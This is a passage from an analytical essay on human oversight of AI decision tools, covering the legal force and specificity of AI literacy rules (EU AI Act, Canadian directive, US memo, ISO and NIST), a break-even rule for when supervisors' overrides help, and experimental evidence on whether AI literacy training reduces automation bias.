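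Procurement does the same on a larger scale, because a public buyer can require certification or a training plan from every bidder. This partly solves the problem of the two recruitment agencies, but only for customers who ask for such evidence. It also brings back the burden on small firms, since a small supplier may find an audit harder to afford than the training.

The slowest route is through negligence, the area of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Courts have to decide what a careful organisation would have done, and published standards are useful evidence of that. An organisation cannot always defend itself by showing that its competitors took no more care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so they missed the weather warnings.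 No law required tugs to carry radios and few owners supplied them, but the appeals court still held the tugs' owner responsible.

An employer that gave its recruiter no training on the ranking tool could face a similar argument. The applicant's lawyer could cite the NIST framework and the ISO standard and ask why the employer had followed neither. The Bundesnetzagentur's remark that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care supports this argument. The standards would not decide the case, and their weight would vary between legal systems. An employer that followed a respected standard can also use it to show that it was careful, even if the supervisor never had time to open the applications.

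Voluntary guidance becomes expected in practice sooner when the law is vague. From December 2027, employers will have to show that their supervisors have the "necessary competence", but the Act gives no test for it. Many will probably use an ISO certificate or a set of tiers because they need some evidence on file. If enough of them do, an authority may start to ask the others why they have nothing similar.

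### Binding rules for public bodies outside the EU

Interface describes the EU as the first jurisdiction with a binding AI literacy duty across the whole economy. Governments elsewhere have set binding training rules for their own use of AI, and these rules are narrower but in some respects more precise.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since April 2020. Before using an automated system to make or support an administrative decision, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system on one of four levels, from decisions with little, easily reversible impact to those with very serious and irreversible effects. In the 2023 version of the directive, the training requirements rise with the level:

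| Impact level | Training requirement |
|---|---|
| I | None |
| II | Documentation on the system's design and functionality |
| III | The same documentation, and completed training courses |
| IV | The same documentation, recurring courses, and a means of verifying that staff completed them |

An auditor could check most of this in an afternoon, but would struggle to check "necessary competence" as quickly. The directive does not apply to private employers, however, and the government largely enforces it internally. A department that ignores it answers to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued it, and does not face a fine based on turnover.

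The US rule is in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget sent to federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that the people operating these systems are trained and assessed well enough to interpret the output and manage the risks. This is one of several minimum practices that agencies had a year to put in place. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, with written reasons.

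The memorandum is less exact than the Canadian table because it lets agencies work out the details of the training. But its sanction addresses the problem much more directly, because switching off the system protects the next applicant, while a fine may reach an employer years after the applicants have found other jobs. The waiver weakens this protection, because the official who grants it works for the agency that wants to use the system.

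### Force and specificity

Legal force and specificity vary independently, so it helps to give each instrument a rough rating on both. Force here means the consequences an organisation can face for not complying. Specificity means how easily an outsider could tell whether the organisation had complied by reading the instrument's text and the organisation's records.

| Instrument | Force | Specificity |
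|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Medium: binding, with mostly national penalties | Low: suitable measures, no set level |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | High once it applies: fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Low: four requirements, none defined |
| Canadian directive | Medium: binding on federal departments only | High: set requirements for each level |
| M-25-21 | Medium: binding on federal agencies, which can grant waivers | Medium: names the abilities, leaves the training open |
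| ISO/IEC 42001 | Low, unless a contract requires it | Medium: exact about procedure, open about content |
| NIST framework | Low, unless a contract or court relies on it | Low to medium: outcomes without thresholds |
| Bundesnetzagentur guidance | Low: advice from a regulator | Medium: suggested content and records |
| Interface tiers | None: a proposal | High for supervisors: a documented assessment reviewed yearly |

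None of the instruments that bind private employers is specific, and the most specific instruments bind only a government or no one. So although a binding duty has stronger consequences than voluntary guidance, it often does not require more of an employer. An employer that does only what Article 4 requires can run a reasonable course and file the attendance list. One that applies ISO/IEC 42001 to its hiring tool has to determine what its recruiters need to know and check whether they learned it, but it can stop applying the standard whenever it likes unless it has promised someone to continue.

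An advantage of a vague duty is that it can expand as people learn more about how supervisors fail. If a hiring scandal came before a court in 2029, the judges could decide that 96 seconds per CV was never "necessary support", even though no written rule had set that standard beforehand. If the Act had required only one course a year, the employer could have shown compliance by producing the certificate. The drawback of a vague duty is that employers can't be sure what it requires in the meantime, and small employers are the least able to pay a lawyer to estimate it.

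A precise duty can also require the wrong thing. Canada's strictest training rule calls for a means of verifying that staff completed their courses. An attendance register can do that, but it would not show whether staff could spot a wrong decision. Interface advises against certifying AI literacy yet because, without a validated way to measure literacy, a certificate could become a box-ticking exercise. A recruiter could complete every course, hold the certificate, and still approve the list that left out the applicant ranked 140th.

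## What a supervisor must be able to do, in numbers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers human oversight effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, which they define to include unfair as well as inaccurate outputs.

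Treating supervision as error detection lets an employer work out how good a supervisor has to be, though it leaves out some things people want from supervision, such as having a person to complain to.

### Four outcomes and a break-even rule

Suppose the ranking tool gives a yes or a no for each applicant, and the recruiter either accepts the answer or overrules it. There are four possible outcomes:

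| | The output was right | The output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She accepts it** | Following right advice | Following wrong advice |
| **She overrules it** | Harmful override | Corrective override |

Automation bias leads supervisors to follow wrong advice. Overriding correct advice gets less attention, although it does the same damage. A good applicant loses an interview whether the software or the recruiter turned them down.

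Three rates determine whether the recruiter helps. Let e be the system's error rate, h the share of wrong outputs that she overrules, and f the share of right outputs that she overrules. After her review, the errors consist of the wrong outputs she let through and the right outputs she spoiled:

final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without her, the error rate would be e. Subtracting e from both sides shows that she reduces errors only if

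h·e > f·(1 − e)

Her corrective overrides must outnumber her harmful ones. An employer can check this by finding out whether she or the tool was right each time she overruled it, without knowing how many errors she missed.

Suppose the tool makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 50 errors. The recruiter catches half of these errors but wrongly overrules 5% of the 950 correct decisions. She removes 25 errors and adds 47.5, so the total rises from 50 to 72.5. If she wrongly overruled only 1% of the correct decisions, the total would fall to 34.5.

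A recruiter who approved everything would have h and f of zero and leave all 50 errors uncorrected. That recruiter would be useless, but would do less damage than the conscientious supervisor who raises the total to 72.5 errors.

| System's error rate | h | f | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 50 | 72.5 |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 50 | 34.5 |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 10 | 14.9 |
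| 1% | 50% | 0.3% | 10 | 8.0 |

The second and third rows describe the same supervisor, with the same skill. She is useful when the system is wrong 5% of the time and harmful when it is wrong 1% of the time, because the more accurate a system is, the better its supervisor must be at telling wrong outputs from right ones. To break even, she must be 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one at the 5% error rate, and 99 times as likely at the 1% rate.

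The rule slightly favors supervisors because it assumes that overruling a wrong answer produces a right one. That holds for yes/no decisions, but a recruiter who rejects a bad shortlist may replace it with another bad one. If she sees only the top five applicants, her h for everyone else is zero.

### How real supervisors measure up

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a more general version of this rule and apply it to seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The published counts make it possible to calculate e, h and f. Here are two of the studies:

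| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Wrong AI outputs | 306 | 2,865 |
| Wrong outputs overruled (h) | 203 (66%) | 1,199 (42%) |
| Right outputs overruled (f) | 249 (20%) | 424 (5.5%) |
| Errors in the final decisions | 352 | 2,090 |

The radiologists who read the knee scans caught a much larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but they still made the results worse because they overruled a fifth of the correct outputs, which outnumbered the wrong ones about four to one. The endoscopists caught fewer than half of the errors but accepted most of the correct outputs.

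The endoscopists also had an easier task, in a sense, because their system was wrong 27% of the time. If it had been wrong only 5% of the time, with the same h and f, they would have raised the number of errors per 1,000 cases from 50 to about 81. But they might overrule the system less often if they knew it was more accurate.

The final decisions were more accurate than the AI alone in three of the seven studies, the same three in which clinicians working alone were more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the problem in the other four a "dominance trap", where a strong AI makes people less likely to correct it. This doesn't describe the knee study very well, since the radiologists intervened many times but couldn't tell well enough when they should.

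Figures from outside medicine look similar. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If the ratings were yes/no decisions, the experts would reduce errors only when the system was wrong more than about 18% of the time.

The best-known summary of the wider research is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining the two improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. Most of this research predated generative AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that the meta-analysis found no overall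 effect in either direction when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They ended up with 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI alone.

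The gain of 0.53 is a good reason to give a recruiter a tool, but it is not evidence that the recruiter improves the tool's decisions, which is the purpose of supervision. The pooled figures also average results that varied widely between experiments, and the human checks on the AI agents' work were small. Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test.

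Theory predicts much the same pattern. According to *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), a person and an aid can help each other most when they are about equally good at telling cases apart. If the aid is much better and the person trusts it too little, the pair does worse than the aid alone.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far every error has counted the same, but a radiologist would rather order an unnecessary second scan than miss a tumour. Let M be the cost of letting a wrong output through, and O the cost of a harmful override. Supervision is then worthwhile, leaving aside the supervisor's wages, if

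h·e·M > f·(1 − e)·O

The supervisor who raised the errors from 50 to 72.5 made 25 corrective overrides and 47.5 harmful ones, so she is worth having if a missed error is more than 1.9 times as bad as a harmful override. If the software keeps calling scans clear, and a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a second scan, she easily meets that threshold. If the system were wrong only 1% of the time, the threshold would rise to 9.9, and she would barely meet it.

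The direction of the override matters a lot. When the software flags a possible tumour and the radiologist changes the answer to "clear", a harmful override misses a tumour, while a corrective one only saves an unneeded scan. If these outcomes are weighted as before and 5% of the flags are wrong, she would have to be 190 times as likely to overrule a wrong flag as a right one to avoid doing net harm. A hospital could reasonably let one radiologist add a warning but require two to remove one.

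Somebody also has to decide whose losses count. An employer loses little by wrongly rejecting a strong applicant if the other applicants are good, but the applicant may miss out on a job. The AI Act's oversight rules exist to protect people such as the applicant, so an employer that counted only its own losses would not serve that purpose.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use, separates two reasons a supervisor might catch more errors. These are sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, which is how readily she overrules the system given the same evidence.

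The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where h is the share of wrong outputs a supervisor overrules, f is the share of right outputs she overrules, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. If she overrules right and wrong outputs equally often, her d′ is zero, however many errors she catches. If she overrules 50% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, her d′ is about 1.64.

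Suppose her manager tells her to be more sceptical, and she lowers the amount of evidence she needs before overruling. In the standard version of the model, h and f rise together while d′ stays put. The system below is again wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases:

| Her attitude, with the same sensitivity | h | f | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sceptical | 80% | 21% | about 210 |
| As before | 50% | 5% | 72.5 |
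| More trusting | 20% | 0.6% | about 46 |

The sceptical supervisor catches 40 of the 50 errors, so she would score very well on any test that counted only catches. But she also overrules about 200 correct outputs, so she should trust the machine more. Even with the best threshold, she could reduce the errors only from 50 to about 46, because her sensitivity is too low for the task.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's AI skills, explains that the best threshold for overruling a system depends on its error rate and on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong output is as harmful as overruling a right one, and the system is wrong 5% of the time, the supervisor should overrule only on evidence at least 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one. The paper, whose authors are developing a commercial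 test, recommends that tests include true but surprising statements alongside the errors, so that people who suspect everything do not score well.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested the effect of telling people to be sceptical of AI advice. In the experiment, 131 people sorted images into two categories, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. One group received neutral instructions, and the other was asked to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. The advice improved sensitivity (the ability to tell the two kinds of image apart) by 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the cautious one. The request for caution reduced reliance on wrong advice slightly at most, and it also made people use right advice less.

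The participants were students and online volunteers with little at stake, and they received the instruction only once, before they started. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. Still, a one-off warning about automation bias, which is roughly what the cheapest training course would offer, seems unlikely to improve supervisors much.

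Showing people more of how a system works can also change their bias toward following its advice without helping them find errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants could see what the AI had concluded from each source. Seeing the two conclusions agree made people follow the advice more often, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Seeing them conflict made no difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that researchers can miss such shifts in bias if they measure only overall performance.

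People sometimes trust AI too little. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they changed their minds only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Because they mostly stuck to their first opinion, a reminder to be sceptical would have made many of them even less willing to accept correct advice.

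Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by keeping the judgements separate. A person and the AI decide independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer makes the decision. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It was also less accurate in the cases where the AI was wrong. It may therefore suit an organisation that wants the fewest errors overall better than one that mainly wants protection from the AI's mistakes.

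Most of this evidence comes from people who are not professional supervisors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right times, 20 of which used novices. A radiologist presumably starts with a higher d′ for scans than a volunteer, but the knee study suggests this may not be enough.

### Rare errors and minutes per case

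The break-even rule treats h as fixed, but h probably falls as the system improves. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper about language models, summarises research showing that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. A recruiter who checks 40 outputs a day from a system with a 1% error rate sees one wrong output every two and a half days, on average. If she catches only 30% of the wrong outputs, she can overrule no more than about three in every 1,000 right outputs and still break even.

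A supervisor who fails the rule on an ordinary day may still be worth keeping, because systems do not always fail at a steady rate. Suppose a faulty update raises the error rate from 1% to 30%. A supervisor with an h of 50% and an f of 1% would cut 300 errors per 1,000 cases to 157. She adds about five errors to each ordinary batch of the same size, so she prevents more errors than she adds if more than about one batch in 30 is faulty. She helps most if she notices the fault quickly, but in the experiment by Peters and Scharlau, people's trust did not change much when the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 75%. Trust fell only after accuracy dropped further.

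Time pressure can do two kinds of damage. If the recruiter has time to check only half of the outputs, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread, h and f both halve. With a 5% error rate, she would then cut 50 errors to about 42 instead of 34.5, which is half the reduction.

If she instead rushes through all of them, her sensitivity may fall, and she could do harm. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (2016) describes how accuracy falls as people have to decide faster. The resulting mistakes can lead to complaints and requests for explanation, which take up more of the team's time and cause more mistakes. A recruiter with 96 seconds per CV who also has to answer emails from rejected applicants is in roughly this position.

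More time does not guarantee better judgement. In one of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, people checked answers from a language model they knew was usually but not always right. After researching the answers online, they became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Extra time helps only if the supervisor uses it to look for evidence that could prove the system wrong.

### What training can and cannot supply

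*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. Causal power means being able to change what the system does or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what to do about it. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

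Under the break-even rule, a supervisor without causal power has an h of zero, even if she spots every error. If she may change only half of the outputs she objects to, her h is at most half of what it would be if she could change them all. Noticing an error and acting on it are separate steps in practice too. In *EduPanel*, the experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so what they noticed had little effect on their scores.

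Sterz and colleagues think that training could in principle help with all four conditions. But it helps with some much more than others, and each also depends on things that a course cannot provide:

| Condition | What training could add | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Knowing how and when to use the controls | Working controls, permission to use them, and time to act |
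| Epistemic access | Practice with the system's typical errors | Expertise in the job, access to the files, an understandable system, enough time |
| Self-control | Noticing when attention slips | Rest, manageable hours, work that is not too dull |
| Fitting intentions | Understanding what the role is for | Motivation, and no penalty or conflict of interest that discourages overriding |

Training probably helps most with epistemic access. Someone who has practised on a system's errors may recognise them later, though controlled trials would need to test whether this happens reliably. It is hard to see how a course could help a recruiter whose manager always reverses her changes. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options", and a stop button that doesn't work is another example.

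Much of a supervisor's self-control depends on the job. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails, and blaming the person won't fix it. Inattention to a reliable system can also grow into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work stimulating and giving supervisors some autonomy, partly because people who find their contribution meaningful are more likely to want to do the work well.

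Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes a person more likely to meet the four conditions, not as a condition itself. Article 26(2) of the AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach, since it requires competence but does not mention intentions. It also requires authority, which corresponds fairly closely to causal power. But its wording does not clearly stop an employer from appointing a competent recruiter with full authority whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly.

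Accountability can also make a supervisor's decisions worse. A recruiter who must justify her decisions may check them more carefully. But if she has to file a report only when she overrules the tool, she has a reason to approve outputs she believes are wrong. In signal detection terms, the reporting rule changes her response bias. More training would not remove that incentive, but asking her to briefly explain some approvals too might.

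## Whether AI literacy training makes people catch errors

An employer that needs a competent supervisor will probably start by sending someone on a course, since courses are easy to buy and document. The course is worth having if people who take it then overrule more of the system's wrong outputs without overruling more of its right ones. Few experiments test this directly, and most of those use pupils or volunteers, but one team has tested doctors.

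### Doctors after a 20-hour course

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, which they report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write requests that get good answers, and how to evaluate those answers critically.

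Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions or ignore them. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors marked each answer without knowing which group it came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

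| | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in the reasoning score was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The averages understate how badly doctors did on the flawed cases, because half the cases in the right-hand column had no errors. If both groups did equally well on the error-free cases, the doctors given flawed suggestions got the diagnosis right only about 62% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong.

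Participants could choose whether to use ChatGPT. About 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the errors as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. If untrained doctors given the same flawed suggestions would have scored 60%, the training prevented about half of the drop in accuracy. If they would have scored 73%, the 20 hours of training had no effect. The results fit both possibilities and rule out only that such a course removes automation bias. An employer that treats a certificate as proof of competence is assuming roughly that training removes this bias.

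An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also does not show whether AI training helps people catch errors, because all 60 of its doctors had been trained.

### Trained and untrained people compared

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 final-year pupils in Estonia to an untrained group, which read a brief introduction to ChatGPT, or a trained group, which read a longer text that also explained how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly. The pupils then attempted eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT that they could accept or reject. Half of the answers were wrong.

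| | Brief introduction | Longer lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The small fall in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance, but the rise in right answers rejected was statistically significant. If both estimates are taken at face value, the lesson led pupils to reject an average of about 0.3 more wrong answers and 0.7 more right ones each, which is a net loss under the break-even rule.

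This is weak evidence about the effect of a proper course, because the sample was tiny and the longer text took only about 3.4 extra minutes to read. Across both groups, pupils rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times, but in 47 of those cases they then chose another wrong answer because they couldn't solve the puzzle themselves.

A longer lesson for younger pupils had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils at a French school who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. The workshop explained how language models work and fail. Pupils also predicted whether a prompt (the written request to a chatbot) would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt.

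Two days later, all 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

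The trained pupils accepted good prompts almost as often as the other pupils, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, which is closer to what a supervisor does. However, the poor answers resulted from poor prompts, and the researchers planted no errors for the pupils to find.

The workshop did not clearly improve pupils' ability to tell good prompts from poor ones. Trained pupils had a d′ of 0.53 and the others 0.28, a difference that could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop instead helped pupils act on problems they had noticed, which would be useful for supervisors too.

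The comparison has weaknesses. The school's timetable determined which classes got the workshop, so the trained classes may already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were the less keen ones, the trained group's results would look better than they should.

Harvard's D3 Institute describes an experiment with management consultants that comes closest to comparing trained and untrained professionals. One task was a brand strategy case on which GPT-4 tended to mislead people. Consultants working without AI got the answer right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also received an overview of how to write good prompts.

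Some of the gap between the two GPT-4 groups may be chance, and teaching people to get more out of a tool is different from teaching them to check it. But the Pakistani doctors' training also covered prompt writing. If an employer's course is mostly about prompts, the recruiter may become more eager to use the ranking tool but no better at supervising it.

### Four kinds of training

The word "training" covers quite different things, and a recruiter could learn any of these:

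| Kind of training | What the recruiter would learn |
|---|---|
| General facts about AI | Hiring software learns from past decisions and can repeat old prejudices |
| Known failures of one system | This tool gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment |
| Practice with feedback | Which mistakes she missed in a set of old shortlists |
| Expertise in the task | What a good applicant for this job looks like |

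**General facts** are the cheapest to teach, but the evidence that teaching them helps is the most mixed. The Estonian lesson taught mostly general facts. Yet Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. They also cite a study in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar". But that study did not train anyone, and clinicians who read up on machine learning probably differ from their colleagues in other ways.

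In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then practised on cases with a chatbot. They still did not reliably recognise when the AI's influence helped them and when it harmed them. Knowing about AI can even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

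Teaching **the known failures of one system** seems more promising, because the supervisor then knows where to look. Puppart and Aru mention an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people followed an AI's wrong advice significantly less after reading a short warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. The recruiter's equivalent would be a note to open the files of applicants with career gaps.

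But trainers can only teach failures that someone has already discovered. The provider may not have tested for a failure or may have left it out of the instructions, and a software update can make an earlier list of known failures wrong. There is also little direct evidence from professionals for this kind of training, so the case for it rests more on common sense than on trials.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested **practice with feedback** on 234 people, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI's help. Some first worked through eight practice reviews, where the AI was wrong half the time, and learned after each one whether its advice had been correct. Afterwards they relied on the AI less, but they were no better at choosing when to rely on it. The researchers suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people underestimate it.

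That kind of distrust can last. In Peters and Scharlau's image-sorting experiments, people's confidence in the AI fell as its advice got worse and did not fully recover when the advice improved, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* from their research centre, TRR 318. A training session full of AI errors might therefore leave a supervisor too suspicious of a system that is usually right.

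Doctors can also fail to learn from feedback. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each outcome immediately, but they generally kept trusting the labels. In another experiment, the drug had no effect on any patient, and the doctors did not notice that either.

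This may be partly because the labels affected what the doctors saw. If a doctor gives the drug mostly to patients labelled as sensitive, she will see more of them recover, which seems to confirm the label. The recruiter is in a worse position, because she learns nothing about the applicants she never interviews. Her practice would have to include files like that of the applicant ranked 140th, and someone would have to tell her afterwards that the ranking was wrong.

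There is rather better evidence that **expertise in the task** helps people catch errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested people on tutoring decisions and found that experienced tutors followed wrong AI suggestions less often than online volunteers did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that experience also reduced automation bias among radiologists reading mammograms, though it did not remove it. The experiment by Vinas and colleagues is a weak counterexample because the disease was invented, so nobody could have had medical knowledge of it.

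These comparisons do not prove that expertise was the cause, because tutors may also care more about tutoring than volunteers do. But expertise would explain why doubt helped the Estonian pupils so little. An AI course cannot supply expertise in a few hours, so an employer may gain more by choosing an experienced recruiter than by training an inexperienced one.

### How far the results carry over to real work

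The experiments could understate how well supervisors catch errors. The French exercise did not count towards a grade, and the Estonian pupils' reward was a chance to win a book voucher. A radiologist with a real patient presumably tries harder. She can also order another test or ask a colleague, which a doctor working from a written case in an experiment cannot do.

These experiments could also overstate how well supervisors catch errors at work. Half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong in the Estonian puzzles, as were half of the suggestions given to one group of doctors in Pakistan. Errors are harder to catch when a supervisor sees only one wrong output every few days.

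Written cases raise a further problem in fields that depend on visual inspection, because a doctor who spots a contradiction in a paragraph might still miss it in an image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small study of trainees in breast imaging, used written descriptions of scans instead of the scans.

People may also forget their training. The Estonian pupils started their puzzles right after the lesson, and the French pupils took their test two days after the workshop. A recruiter who took a course in January would still have to remember it in November, with sixty shortlists to review.

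So an employer can learn almost nothing about its own staff from the exact percentages in the school experiments. It can more safely apply the general finding that people who have learned about AI's mistakes still accept many of them, because this was also true of the doctors.

### A warning on the screen

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), by the team that ran the Pakistani trial, tested a change to what doctors see. The 72 doctors received six written cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. To qualify, doctors needed at least ten hours of training on language models, including hands-on practice in evaluating the models' output, according to DecenTrialz's copy of the trial registration, which has the same title.

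A randomly chosen group also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard set of test questions, meant to give the doctors a realistic idea of how often it is right. The other was an accuracy rating for each case, colored red, yellow or green like a traffic light. The researchers averaged the assessments of three language models from different families to produce this rating.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the suggestions alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true gain could be quite small. The planted errors in the 2025 trial lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues might recover around half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different doctors.

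The cues helped people who already had training, which suggests that training had left considerable room for improvement. One reason may be that doctors learn from a course to be careful with all six cases, whereas they can see from a traffic light which cases need care. The light can therefore raise their sensitivity as well as shift their response bias.

The trial doesn't show that design can replace training, because it included no untrained doctors, and doctors may need training to know what to do when the light turns yellow. It also tested the two cues together, so either one might have produced most of the effect.

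I would expect the traffic light to work less well outside the experiment.

Researchers planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. Real errors tend to come from hard or unusual cases, where several models may give the same wrong answer. The light would then be green beside a wrong answer, and a doctor who had learned to trust it would be even less likely to check.

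Other additions to the screen have done harm. In *AI Knows Best?*, showing people the AI's written reasoning made them follow wrong suggestions more often, while highlighting the relevant passages made no difference. Raees and Papangelis note in their review that several attempts to improve people's reliance on AI left it unchanged or made it worse. Employers and providers that add warnings therefore need to test them as much as they would a training course.

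### Awareness as a legal duty

A recruiter cannot add a traffic light to the ranking tool herself. Her employer might be able to, but the provider designs the screen. Article 14 requires the provider only to enable awareness of automation bias and does not require anyone to reduce it, an approach that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

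They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a mere duty to notify, and they argue for a stricter reading. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they think a provider that never checks whether its warnings work fails to serve the article's purpose. The evidence from training supports their worry. The Pakistani doctors had studied how to evaluate AI output critically, but flawed suggestions still misled them.

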